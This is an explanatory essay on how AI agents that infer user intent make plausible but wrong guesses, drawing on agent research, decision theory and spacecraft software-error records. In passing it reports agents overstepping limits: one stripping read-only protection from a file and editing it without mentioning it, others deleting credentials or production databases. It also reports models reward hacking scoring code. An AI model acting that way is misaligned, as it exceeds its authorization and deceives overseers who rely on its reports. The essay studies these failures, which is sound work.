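# Plausible wrong guesses by AI agents that infer what the user meant

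## What it means for an agent to infer intent, and how its guesses fail

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a user. It can open files, run commands, send messages and buy things. People rarely tell an agent everything it needs to know, so it has to act on an estimate of what the user wants, not just on the words of the request. An agent that does this is an intent-inferring agent. When its estimate is reasonable but wrong, it can do competent work that the user did not want.

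For example, a user keeps three drafts of a report in one folder and tells an agent to "delete the old draft of the report". One draft is from January, and another is a rewrite from March that the user gave up on. The third is named "old draft" because the user once set it aside, but the user has since gone back to it and was editing it this morning. The user wants the agent to delete the March rewrite.

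An agent that matches the words of the request against the file names deletes the file called "old draft" and the current version with it. This is a literal misreading because the action fits the words but plainly not their purpose. Hardly anyone asks to delete a document they are still writing.

A better agent checks the dates and leaves the current file alone. It may then delete the January draft because the oldest file seems most likely to be "the old draft", a mistake a human assistant could easily make too. A reading is an interpretation of a request that is specific enough to act on. An agent makes a plausible wrong guess when it acts on a reading that a reasonable person could have meant but this user did not. The agent might also delete both the January and the March drafts, assuming that the user wants all superseded drafts removed. The user mentioned one draft, so this is scope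 creep, which means doing more than the user asked for or would think they had authorized. Several papers call it overeager behavior. Or the agent might delete the right file and then restyle the headings of the remaining draft to match how it usually lays out a report. This is a substituted preference, where the agent uses its habitual method, tool or style in place of one that the user chose or would have chosen.

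The user will notice the literal misreading the next time they open the report, but they may not notice for months that the January draft is gone.

### Agents, harnesses and underspecified instructions

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It can write a command to delete a file, but other software has to run it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, sums up the usual view as "Agent = Model + Harness". The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, context and rules for when to stop or ask. Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", but the makers of the main coding products use "harness" for everything except the model.

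*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the loop. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another service, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. In the folder of drafts, the model might first propose to list the files. The harness returns three names and three dates, and the model then proposes a deletion. Whether the deletion happens at once depends on the harness, which may ask the user to confirm every action, run low-risk actions without asking, or never ask. The same guess can therefore lead to a confirmation request or a deleted file.

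Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's trajectory from its outcome. The trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, actions and observed results in one run, and the outcome is the state of the world afterwards. An agent may end its trajectory by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Comparing the two catches a false report of success but not a plausible wrong guess. If an agent deletes the January draft when the user meant a different one, and reports deleting the January draft, its report matches the outcome. The outcome differs from what the user wanted, and the trajectory may contain no evidence of what that was.

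An instruction is underspecified if it has more than one possible reading given the available context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes underspecification, which depends on the words and the context together, from ambiguity, which depends on the words alone. "Delete the old draft" would have been a complete instruction if the user had said a minute earlier that the March rewrite was a dead end.

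In the drafts example, the action is clear but the object is not. She and her colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a user tells an agent to "handle" some pending requests. The agent can easily find the requests, but handling them could mean paying them, rejecting them or telling the user about them. The agent pays the overdue tickets. It could have asked a clarifying question, which is a request to the user for information or permission before acting. But questions take up the user's time, and an agent has to weigh that against the harm a wrong guess could do.

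### Why ordinary requests rely on inference

Agents should still guess what users mean rather than simply do what they are told, because people do not speak in complete specifications, even to one another. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how people manage this. Under his cooperative principle, each party expects the other to contribute what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that point. The same holds for practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six".

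The hearer uses this expectation to infer the speaker's meaning from the words. The entry *Paul Grice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) gives the example of "Could you close the door?", which has the form of a question about ability. A hearer who answers "Yes" and sits still has understood the sentence but missed the request. These inferences can be wrong even when the reasoning is good, and a speaker can cancel them without contradiction. For example, a driver low on fuel who hears that there is a station around the corner will assume that it is open, but the speaker can add that they do not know whether it is.

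Requests to agents rely on the same kind of inference. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) points out that "Delete old documents to free up space" implicitly excludes active projects and files with no backup. Forwarding an email thread to a new vendor requires first removing the internal remarks about pricing strategy. Users would find it tiresome to spell out these conditions, but an agent that never considered them would do real damage.

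A good inference and a bad one can start from very similar sentences. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) studied what coding agents did when users had only asked them questions. Under their rules, "could you add the retry logic?" is a polite request, like the one about the door. "How would you add the retry logic?" is a question about method, and an agent that answers by editing the code has made a decision that belonged to the developer. "Why is this slow?" calls for a diagnosis, not a rewrite, even when the agent wrote the slow code.

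Lim and Neo compare each action with the user's "effective mandate", the authorization in force at that moment given everything the user has said so far. An earlier order to carry out a plan still covers the work it names, and a question in the middle of that work doesn't withdraw or widen the order. The agent's belief that the user clearly wanted a change does not count as authorization. Inferred authorization is permission that nobody gave but that the agent assumes from the goal or context. It has led to some of the worst incidents on record, including deleted production databases.

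### Four failures that are something else

Agents fail when they lack skill as well as when they misread intent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and distinguishes the two kinds of failure. In what the paper calls faulty implementation, the agent attempts the right task but writes code that does not work. In misread intent, it settles on "a plausible concretization" of a request that left something out. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning pages with explicit navigation between them. The agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls, which may have worked perfectly but was not what the developer meant.

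An experiment by Ji and colleagues supports the same distinction. They gave coding agents routine maintenance jobs on software systems and varied only the wording of the instruction, keeping the environment, tools and correct action the same. The less clearly the wording identified the object, the more often the agents that acted changed the wrong one. The agents had no apparent difficulty with the tools in the logs. They picked a likely object from the surroundings and went ahead without confirming that the user meant it, so greater skill at running commands would not have prevented a wrong deletion.

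Wrong guesses about intent differ from invented facts. She and colleagues check whether each part of a proposed action traces back to the user's request, the tools' documentation or the results of earlier steps. An agent that pays an amount found in none of them has invented that amount. When an agent deletes the January draft, by contrast, the file exists, is a draft of the report and is old, and only the choice of that file over the March one lacks support.

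An agent can also understand a rule and break it. If the user had written "don't delete anything without checking with me", deleting any draft without asking would have broken that rule. Lim and Neo describe an agent that tried to edit a file, found it was read-only, removed the protection, made the edit and never mentioned it. The project's instructions listed such files as protected, so the agent did not need to be better at guessing what the user wanted.

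Gaming a score is the failure least like a plausible wrong guess. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, reports cases in which models exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high marks. The models showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. An agent that makes a plausible wrong guess, by contrast, is trying to do what the user wants but has misjudged what that is.

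### Where the borders blur

Scope creep is the hardest to keep separate. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a problem of authorization. Under its definition, an action is overeager if the prompt does not authorize it "explicitly or implicitly" and it either changes something, such as a file or a running process, or reads from a place that the researchers had marked in advance as sensitive.

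The definition is exact once someone has fixed *A*, but the word "implicitly" still leaves room for interpretation. In one of their tests, a user casually asks for a folder of five files to be tidied up. Two are project files, two are trash, and one, named .env.old, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted .env.old. The deletion is scope creep if the request covered only trash, but from the agent's side it is a wrong guess about what counts as trash. The two also overlap in the logs, where Tang and colleagues recorded a misread intent in 39% of the episodes they labeled as overreach.

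Similarly, whether a substituted preference also breaks a rule depends on what the user said. Restyling a report is a poor guess about taste if the user never mentioned a format, but it breaks an instruction if the user asked for the format to stay as it was. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant had made a suggestion that the user never accepted. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents in the test followed the suggestion as though it were the user's own preference, without confirming it.

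Researchers also disagree about when an error has occurred. For She and colleagues, an agent errs when it picks one of several possible readings without good grounds, so an agent that deleted the right draft, the March one, by luck would still be at fault. The definition of a plausible wrong guess given above would not count this as an error, because the user got what they wanted. The two standards will therefore produce different error counts from the same runs.

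It is also unsettled whether a wrong guess is the agent's error or the user's. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of failed agent runs, includes a shopping task that mentions a black lamp when the shop stocks several. It labels the failure "Underspecified User Intent" and assigns the fault to the user. Tang and colleagues would probably have recorded that the agent misread the instruction because it was underspecified. Even with a shared codebook, two researchers on Tang's team who labeled the same 100 episodes agreed on the form of the failure 79% of the time and on its cause only 65% of the time.

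### From literal obedience to sensible guesses

Earlier worries about machines misunderstanding people were mostly about literal obedience. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which the company trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI rewarded the program with the game's own score, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20% higher on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) described this as an example of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the stated objective but defeats its purpose.

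One of OpenAI's proposed remedies was to let the program infer a "common sense" goal from many similar games, since most races are about finishing. The company recognized, several years before any agent could delete a user's draft, that this method could also produce plausible wrong guesses. A program that had learned from racing games where the penalty for leaving the road is small might wrongly conclude that the penalty is also small in a new setting with higher stakes.

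Language models made this sort of inference routine. They learn from human writing, which is full of requests and sensible responses to them, so a current model can infer without being told that the goal of a boat race is to finish it. METR's models cheated even though they understood what the users wanted.

Agents still sometimes fail by taking requests too literally. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ran 16 models through 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements, and the best model met every requirement in only 48.3% of them. This result overstates how often agents fail in everyday use, because they kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and newer models have come out since. But it suggests that an agent can infer a great deal and still miss an obvious exception.

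### What the evidence has to settle

It is not clear whether plausible wrong guesses have replaced literal misreadings as the characteristic failure of agents. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) gives some reason to think they have. It notes that agents tend to settle on the first plausible interpretation they produce, and tests this tendency with simulated users who don't correct a wrong inference. But to be the characteristic failure, such guesses would have to account for a large share of failures in practice, compared with broken rules, faulty work and false reports of success. They would also have to result from inferring intent, not from a weakness that a more literal agent would share.

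The other question is whether people find these errors harder to notice than literal ones. The folder of drafts suggests that they do, but that example is invented, and a user who cared about the January draft might notice within the hour that it was gone. The answer also affects how far we can trust the counts, because Tang and colleagues could record a misreading only when the developer objected to it in the conversation. If wrong guesses are harder to notice, logs of this kind will make them look rarer than they are.

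## Theory: why a good guesser errs confidently

Working out what a user wants is a problem of probability. A request has several possible readings, and the agent has to estimate how likely each one is from the words, the situation and what people usually want. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines these:

P(reading | request, context) ∝ P(reading | context) × P(request | reading, context)

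The first term on the right is the prior, the probability of the reading before the agent saw the words. The second is the likelihood, the probability that a user with that reading in mind would choose those words. The sign ∝ means that the agent multiplies the two for every reading and then scales the results so that they add up to one.

The folder of three drafts illustrates this, with invented numbers. Before the agent reads the request "delete the old draft", it considers the unfinished March rewrite slightly more likely to be unwanted than the January draft, and it nearly rules out the file the user edited this morning.

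| What the user wants deleted | Prior | Chance of saying "the old draft" | Product | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.80 |
| March rewrite | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.081 | 0.18 |
| Current file, named "old draft" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

The words fit the current file best, but its low prior outweighs them, so the agent deletes the January draft.

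Most agents never write out a calculation like this, but some experimental ones do. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that has a language model propose a few possible intents (five in one experiment) and score how well each fits the conversation. Any intent the model doesn't propose gets no weight.

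### Why the errors fall on close alternatives

The agent in the table has a 20% chance of being wrong. The March rewrite accounts for 18 of those percentage points and the literal misreading for the other two. Unless a request has many unlikely readings, most of an agent's errors will come from acting on the best-supported reading when the user meant the next most likely one.

The agent chose the January draft because that was the most plausible reading, so the choice looks plausible even if it is wrong. A typing slip or a software bug would produce a sensible result only by chance. A reviewer who asks whether the deletion makes sense is repeating the agent's own test and will probably get the same result. To catch the error, the reviewer needs information the agent didn't have, such as the fact that the March rewrite was a dead end. The user knows this but may not think to apply it.

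An agent that stops making silly misreadings makes fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of its remaining misreadings will be plausible. These plausible misreadings may still be less common than broken rules or faulty code. The argument assumes that the agent's sense of what is plausible resembles a person's. An agent with a strange prior could be sure of a reading that nobody else would consider.

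Some evidence suggests that models look confident when they pick one of several readings. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They put these questions to five models, including GPT-4.1, and measured the models' uncertainty with 16 methods. When the detail was missing, the models almost never asked for it. They picked a reading and answered, and their measured uncertainty was lower than when they got a clear question wrong.

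One common method of measuring confidence asks a model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. A model that settles on the same reading every time gives consistent answers, so it scores as confident. The score reflects how sure the model is of its answer under that reading, but not whether the reading is right. Goloburda and colleagues tested only question answering and left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For two of their models, asking for a confidence estimate in words worked better than the other methods on this kind of question, so those models may have detected to some extent that something was missing.

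### When to act and when to ask

A probability doesn't tell an agent what to do unless it also knows what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that its preferred reading is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *c* the cost to the user of answering a question. If the agent acts, it loses nothing with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, the loss is *c*. The agent should therefore act when

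(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*

and otherwise ask.

In the drafts example, *p* is 0.80. Suppose the loss from asking a question is 2, in arbitrary units (these numbers are invented too). If there is no backup and the loss from a wrong deletion is 100, the expected loss from acting is 0.20 × 100 = 20, so the agent should ask. If the file goes to a recycle bin and the loss from a wrong deletion is only 5, the expected loss from acting is 1, so the agent should go ahead, even though it is just as unsure as before.

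Now suppose the agent wrongly believes that *p* is 0.99. With 100 at stake, it expects to lose 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is less than the cost of a question, so it deletes the file without asking. The true expected loss is still 20. The agent applied the rule correctly, but its estimate of *p* was wrong. With 5 at stake, the same overconfidence would do no harm, because the agent would have been right to act anyway. Overconfidence does harm when the stakes are high, because it leads the agent to skip a question it should have asked.

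Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a fuller version of this rule in 1999. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* lists "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" among the main problems with the software assistants of the time. His own system, LookOut, worked inside the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

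To decide when a system should act on a guess, Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: the system acts or doesn't act, and the user wants the service or doesn't. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing each form a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. The system should act when the probability is above the point where the lines cross. Adding a third line for asking usually gives two thresholds. The system should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them and act above the upper one. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar is more annoying to a user who is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it opens one.

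Horvitz also tried to reduce the harm from wrong guesses. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user pick. He called this a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly. He gives no figures for how often LookOut guessed wrong, but its mistakes were easy to see and dismiss because an unwanted calendar appeared on the screen. When an agent deletes the wrong draft, nothing appears on the screen to reveal the mistake.

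*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. Its agent estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its final choice, on average, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the penalty for asking. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking for longer when diagnosing a disease, worth ten points, than when guessing an animal, worth one, as it should under this rule. However, the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for the diseases, meaning that they matched the actual success rates less closely. The agent's estimates were therefore worse on the task where it had more to lose.

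The simple rule leaves out the possibility that the user will correct the agent afterwards. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include it, and show that when corrections are easy, an agent can learn what the user wants as well by acting as by asking. Their assistant asked fewer questions once simulated users could correct it. But in the main experiments those users checked each answer against what they wanted, and real users may not. Suppose that a wrong deletion causes a loss of 3 if the user notices and reverses it, and 100 if they don't notice. If they always notice, the expected loss from acting is 0.20 × 3 = 0.6, and the agent should act. If they miss one wrong deletion in ten, the expected loss rises to 0.20 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100) = 2.54, and the agent should ask. So how often agents should guess depends partly on whether people notice plausible errors.

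### Priors that come from other people

A language model gets its prior largely from what other people have written and chosen. Suppose that 100 users in the same situation make the same request to delete a file, and 90 of them mean the oldest one. An agent that always deletes the oldest file is right 90% of the time. If it also claims to be 90% sure, it is perfectly calibrated across the group. But the other ten users may habitually keep their first drafts, and the agent will be wrong every time it guesses for them while still claiming to be 90% sure.

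*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI models, including GPT-5, could give replies that suited 1,000 fictional users. The users' preferences came out in passing over long conversations, for example in an email that the user wanted polished. The models succeeded 48.9% of the time when the preference was stereotypical for that sort of person, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models were relying on what is typical of a population instead of what the individual had revealed. GPT-5 generated and checked the data, so a "stereotype" here is what a model expects of such a person, and the gap may be different for real users.

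*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, attributes the problem to training on pooled preferences, which forces a single model to use one level of formality or detail for everyone. Under Bayes' rule, enough evidence about an individual should outweigh a prior learned from pooled preferences, but only if the agent's model of the user includes the user's true preferences among the possibilities it considers.

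### When the agent has the wrong model of the user

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that take a series of orders from a person who sometimes gives a bad one by mistake. The obedient robot carries out every order. The inferring robot uses the orders to estimate what the person values, then does whatever is best according to that estimate, even if the person has just ordered something else. The paper proves that with a correct model and ideal inference, the inferring robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one. It does better if the person isn't perfectly rational, because it disobeys some of the bad orders.

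The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something that the person cares about. In simulations where ten features of each action mattered to the person, robots whose models included fewer of them disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. An order that only makes sense because of a missing feature looks to the robot like a mistake. For example, an agent might judge drafts by their age and length but not by whether the user has abandoned them. If the user told it to delete the March rewrite because they had abandoned it, the agent might conclude that they had named the wrong file.

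Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm than missing ones. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than a purely obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a richer model. They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is too simple. A robot using one standard estimation method should agree with almost any first order, because it has no earlier orders to weigh against it. If it would have disobeyed many first orders, its model is probably missing something and it should obey. Robots with this check did better in the simulations when features were missing. However, the simulations did not let people explain themselves or robots ask questions.

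An agent can also go wrong by assuming that users choose their words more carefully than they do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider a robot that learns what a person wants by watching them. It already knows that walking on the pavement is fine and has to work out whether walking on the grass is too. If it is, a "literal" person, who is just trying to get somewhere, may take either route, but a "pedagogic" person, who is trying to teach the robot, will deliberately walk on the grass. So a robot that expects to be taught will conclude that the grass is off limits if it sees someone stay on the pavement. If the person wasn't teaching, their route is much weaker evidence than the robot takes it to be.

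Both robots in this paper infer what the person wants, so "literal" does not mean following an order to the letter. The only difference is that the literal robot does not assume that the person acted in order to inform it, while the other robot does. Grice's cooperative hearer also makes that assumption, as does an agent that reasons, "If they had meant the March rewrite, they would have said so."

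Milli and Dragan proved that wrongly expecting to be taught is the worse mistake whenever the person and the robot share the same goal. The four possible pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. a teaching person with a robot that expects teaching
2. a teaching person with a literal robot
3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a robot that expects teaching

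The proof compares each pairing with the next. The first is at least as good as the second because the robot that expects teaching is by definition the best partner for a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching is by definition at least as helpful to a literal robot as not teaching. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

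They then tested the robots on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of colored tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants were only trying to score well, while others knew that another person would learn from their path. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the other robot even with people who were trying to teach. This was partly because the model of a teacher was the better fit for only 70% of them. But when they simulated that mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell only to 90%. That drop is too small to explain the result, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

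Milli and Dragan show that giving a robot a more accurate model of human behavior can make it worse at inferring what people want. Suppose users have three phrases for two files. The first phrase always means one file, the third always means the other, and the second could mean either. A model could predict very well how often people use each phrase and still give the two files equal odds when someone uses the second. Another model could get the frequencies wrong but give higher odds to the file that the second phrase more often means, and it would identify the right file more often.

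Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in contrived cases a tiny error in a model of how people behave can lead to an arbitrarily large error about what they want. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the second error grows at most in proportion to the first, so improving the model usually helps. Some of the wrong assumptions are ordinary. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks the flashier of two packages because they had no way to judge the cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two fairly will learn that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

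### Would a better model solve the problem?

Many of these results come from toy worlds or models that newer ones have surpassed, and better models should make fewer wrong guesses. But the problem may not go away as models improve, because an agent's accuracy, its calibration and the information available to it each set a separate limit.

A more accurate agent makes fewer errors, but it isn't always safe for it to stop asking. If the agent's chance of being right about the drafts rose from 0.80 to 0.95, the expected loss from an irreversible deletion would fall from 20 to 5, which is still more than the loss of 2 from asking a question. With these losses, the agent should act without asking only if it is more than 98% likely to be right.

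More capable models seem to be better calibrated, but they are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before they started, and every model was overconfident. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the gap between predicted and actual success was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents judged their work after finishing it, and a Gemini model predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. Both studies measured confidence in completing a task, not in understanding the user, so they are only indirect evidence about wrong guesses.

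More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions at its higher reasoning settings. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it was answering the right question. Training that rewards a good guess more than a question would also push models to guess instead of asking.

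The last limit is that a request may not contain enough information to show what the user meant. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by gaps in a model's knowledge from uncertainty caused by the request itself, as in "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model that knew the winner of every championship would still not know which championship the user meant. Similarly, if two users send the same words in the same visible circumstances but want different files deleted, no agent can satisfy both without asking. Dong and colleagues make the same point about a flight-booking request that omits the budget and departure time.

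A more capable agent can sometimes raise this limit by searching more thoroughly. It might find an old message in which the user called the March rewrite a dead end. But some details are not recorded anywhere. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, separates details that an agent could infer from those it could only get by asking. It also examines the failed runs of two agents. In some, the agent accepted an app's pre-filled value without considering that the user might want something else. In others, the agent recognized that a detail was missing and filled it in from the user's history or from what seemed likely. Of Claude Sonnet 5's 79 failures, 89% included at least one error about the user's preferences, although the benchmark was designed to test preferences.

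Even a perfectly calibrated agent would make some plausible wrong guesses. If it were 80% sure which draft the user meant, it would ask before deleting anything permanently. But it would move a draft to the recycle bin without asking, and one time in five it would pick the wrong one.

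## Records from human projects and earlier software that guessed

Programmers had to work out what other people meant long before AI agents did. Records of what went wrong include surveys of companies and NASA's files on errors in its spacecraft software. Some older programs also guessed what their users meant, and the results are well documented. These records show what happens after someone acts on a reasonable misunderstanding and how long it can go unnoticed, but we can't use them to estimate how often a language model guesses wrong.

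### How people misunderstand a requirement

A requirement is a statement of what software should do. People who write requirements leave a lot out, often because it seems too obvious to mention. Researchers call this unstated information tacit knowledge. Suppose a payroll clerk asks for a program that pays staff on the last day of the month. When that day is a Sunday, the company has always paid on the Friday before, but the clerk doesn't think to say so. The developer makes a sensible guess and has the program pay on the next working day. The clerk learns that the guess was wrong when staff complain that their pay is late.

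Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, describe a case from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A tester assumed that a telemetry channel, a stream of data from the spacecraft, gave a counter's current value. It gave the highest value the counter had reached, so the figure stayed the same after a reset and the tester reported a fault. The software was working as intended, because the fault-protection system needed to know the worst case over a period. Lutz and Mikulski call the misunderstanding reasonable and warn that someone could make the same mistake after launch. The tester discovered the mistake only because of the reset, since the current and highest values of a counter that only goes up are the same until it is reset.

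Vague and unstated requirements are common complaints in the industry. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, report on a survey of 228 companies in 10 countries, part of a series known as NaPiRE. One person at each company chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21 and marked any that had been a major cause of project failure. These four came up most often:

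| Problem | Companies that chose it | Of those, companies that blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Poor communication between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Changing goals or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Underspecified requirements | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |

*Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports that 42% of the 74 Brazilian companies chose underspecified requirements as a problem, compared with 29% of the rest. The questionnaire describes these requirements as too abstract and open to various interpretations, much like an underspecified instruction to an agent.

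The companies most often blamed their problems on lack of time and on inexperienced staff. One respondent wrote that "Customers have no time to explain what they actually need", and another that their team "believes to be very qualified to understand the business". Either situation could lead a developer to guess. But the survey collected opinions, and its figures are counts of companies rather than of mistakes. A developer may also respond to a vague requirement by asking a question instead of guessing wrong, and the survey can't show how often that happened.

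### What the spacecraft records show

Defect records come closer to counting mistakes. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors found late in the testing of Voyager and Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. She took the 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had serious or catastrophic effects, and traced each one from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, then to the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely.

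In about half of these errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. The main human cause was a failure to recognize or understand the requirements. Faults in how parts of the system worked together came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, not within them. The less dangerous errors more often came from the design stage, so on these two missions misunderstood requirements mattered most in the more dangerous errors.

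A failure to recognize a requirement can mean that someone misread it or that nobody wrote it down. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a missing requirement. In those cases, the developer may have guessed, or may never have thought about the situation.

Lutz and Mikulski counted misunderstandings separately from missing requirements. Among 463 problem reports from the testing of the Mars Exploration Rovers, 49 revealed a requirement that nobody had identified. In another 31, the software was right and the testers had misunderstood what it was supposed to do. Among nearly 200 critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight, 18 revealed a new requirement and five were misunderstandings. Misunderstandings made up about 7% of the reports from testing and 3% of the critical ones from flight. These small shares leave out misreadings by developers that ended up in the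 software, and they come from projects with far more detailed specifications than people give agents.

The consequences of a missing requirement can be hard to detect. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examined 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in spacecraft and aircraft. In 85% of the incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. A simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped responding, but detecting wrong output takes a person or a second system with some idea of what the output should have been.

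Prokop judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of the incidents. In one of them, F-22 fighters had problems in 2007 when they crossed the international date line on their first overseas deployment. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement for this in advance, and suggests that a realistic test might have been a better way to find the problem. Only 16% of the incidents were programming errors in the traditional sense. However, the sample includes only failures serious enough to leave a public record, so it probably leaves out wrong outputs that did no harm.

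### The dispute over late corrections

The software engineer Barry Boehm argued in 1976 that mistakes become far more expensive to fix the later a project finds them. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* made the idea famous. In a widely copied chart adapted from it, the cost of correcting a requirements error rises about 40-fold between the requirements stage and acceptance testing, when users try the product. The usual explanation is that a single sentence in a specification can determine hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation, all of which have to change if the sentence is wrong. On this view, misunderstanding what the customer wants is one of the most expensive mistakes a developer can make, because it happens at the start and may not be discovered until the end.

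Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that the evidence that delayed issues are harder to resolve was thin and old. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or his related papers, which used data from four companies in the 1970s. One later report listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects, and four of the other entries were made-up examples.

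They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their work by the minute. To estimate how long each correction took, they divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed. The median requirements error took 13 minutes to resolve when developers reviewed the requirements, 10 minutes when they tested individual pieces of code, 33 minutes when they tested the pieces together and 24 minutes when they tested the whole system. These differences were not statistically significant. The only statistically significant increase in the whole data set was threefold.

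The projects were mostly small and short, with a median length of 61 days. All of them used a development method designed to catch errors early. The method came from the Software Engineering Institute, where two of the four researchers worked. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in very large or complex systems. They didn't take into account how serious each defect was.

The most important limit for wrong guesses is that the data stop at delivery. Reviews and most tests compare the software with the requirements as the team understands them, so if the whole team shares a misunderstanding, the software can pass every check and still disappoint the customer. The projects recorded too few requirements errors in acceptance testing to calculate a figure for that stage. Menzies and colleagues cite a 1995 report from the telecommunications company Nortel that does cover software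 in use, and it found that repair costs rose exponentially between system testing and the field. Their own study is good evidence that a misunderstanding can be cheap to correct if the team catches it during development, but it doesn't measure the cost of one that only the customer can recognize.

### Why developers build things nobody asked for

Gold plating, or adding features or polish that nobody requested, was one of the 21 problems in the NaPiRE survey but didn't make the overall top ten. It reached the top five only among medium-sized companies that planned their projects in detail up front, where two of the four companies chose it. Gold plating may be rare, or developers may not think of extra work as a problem.

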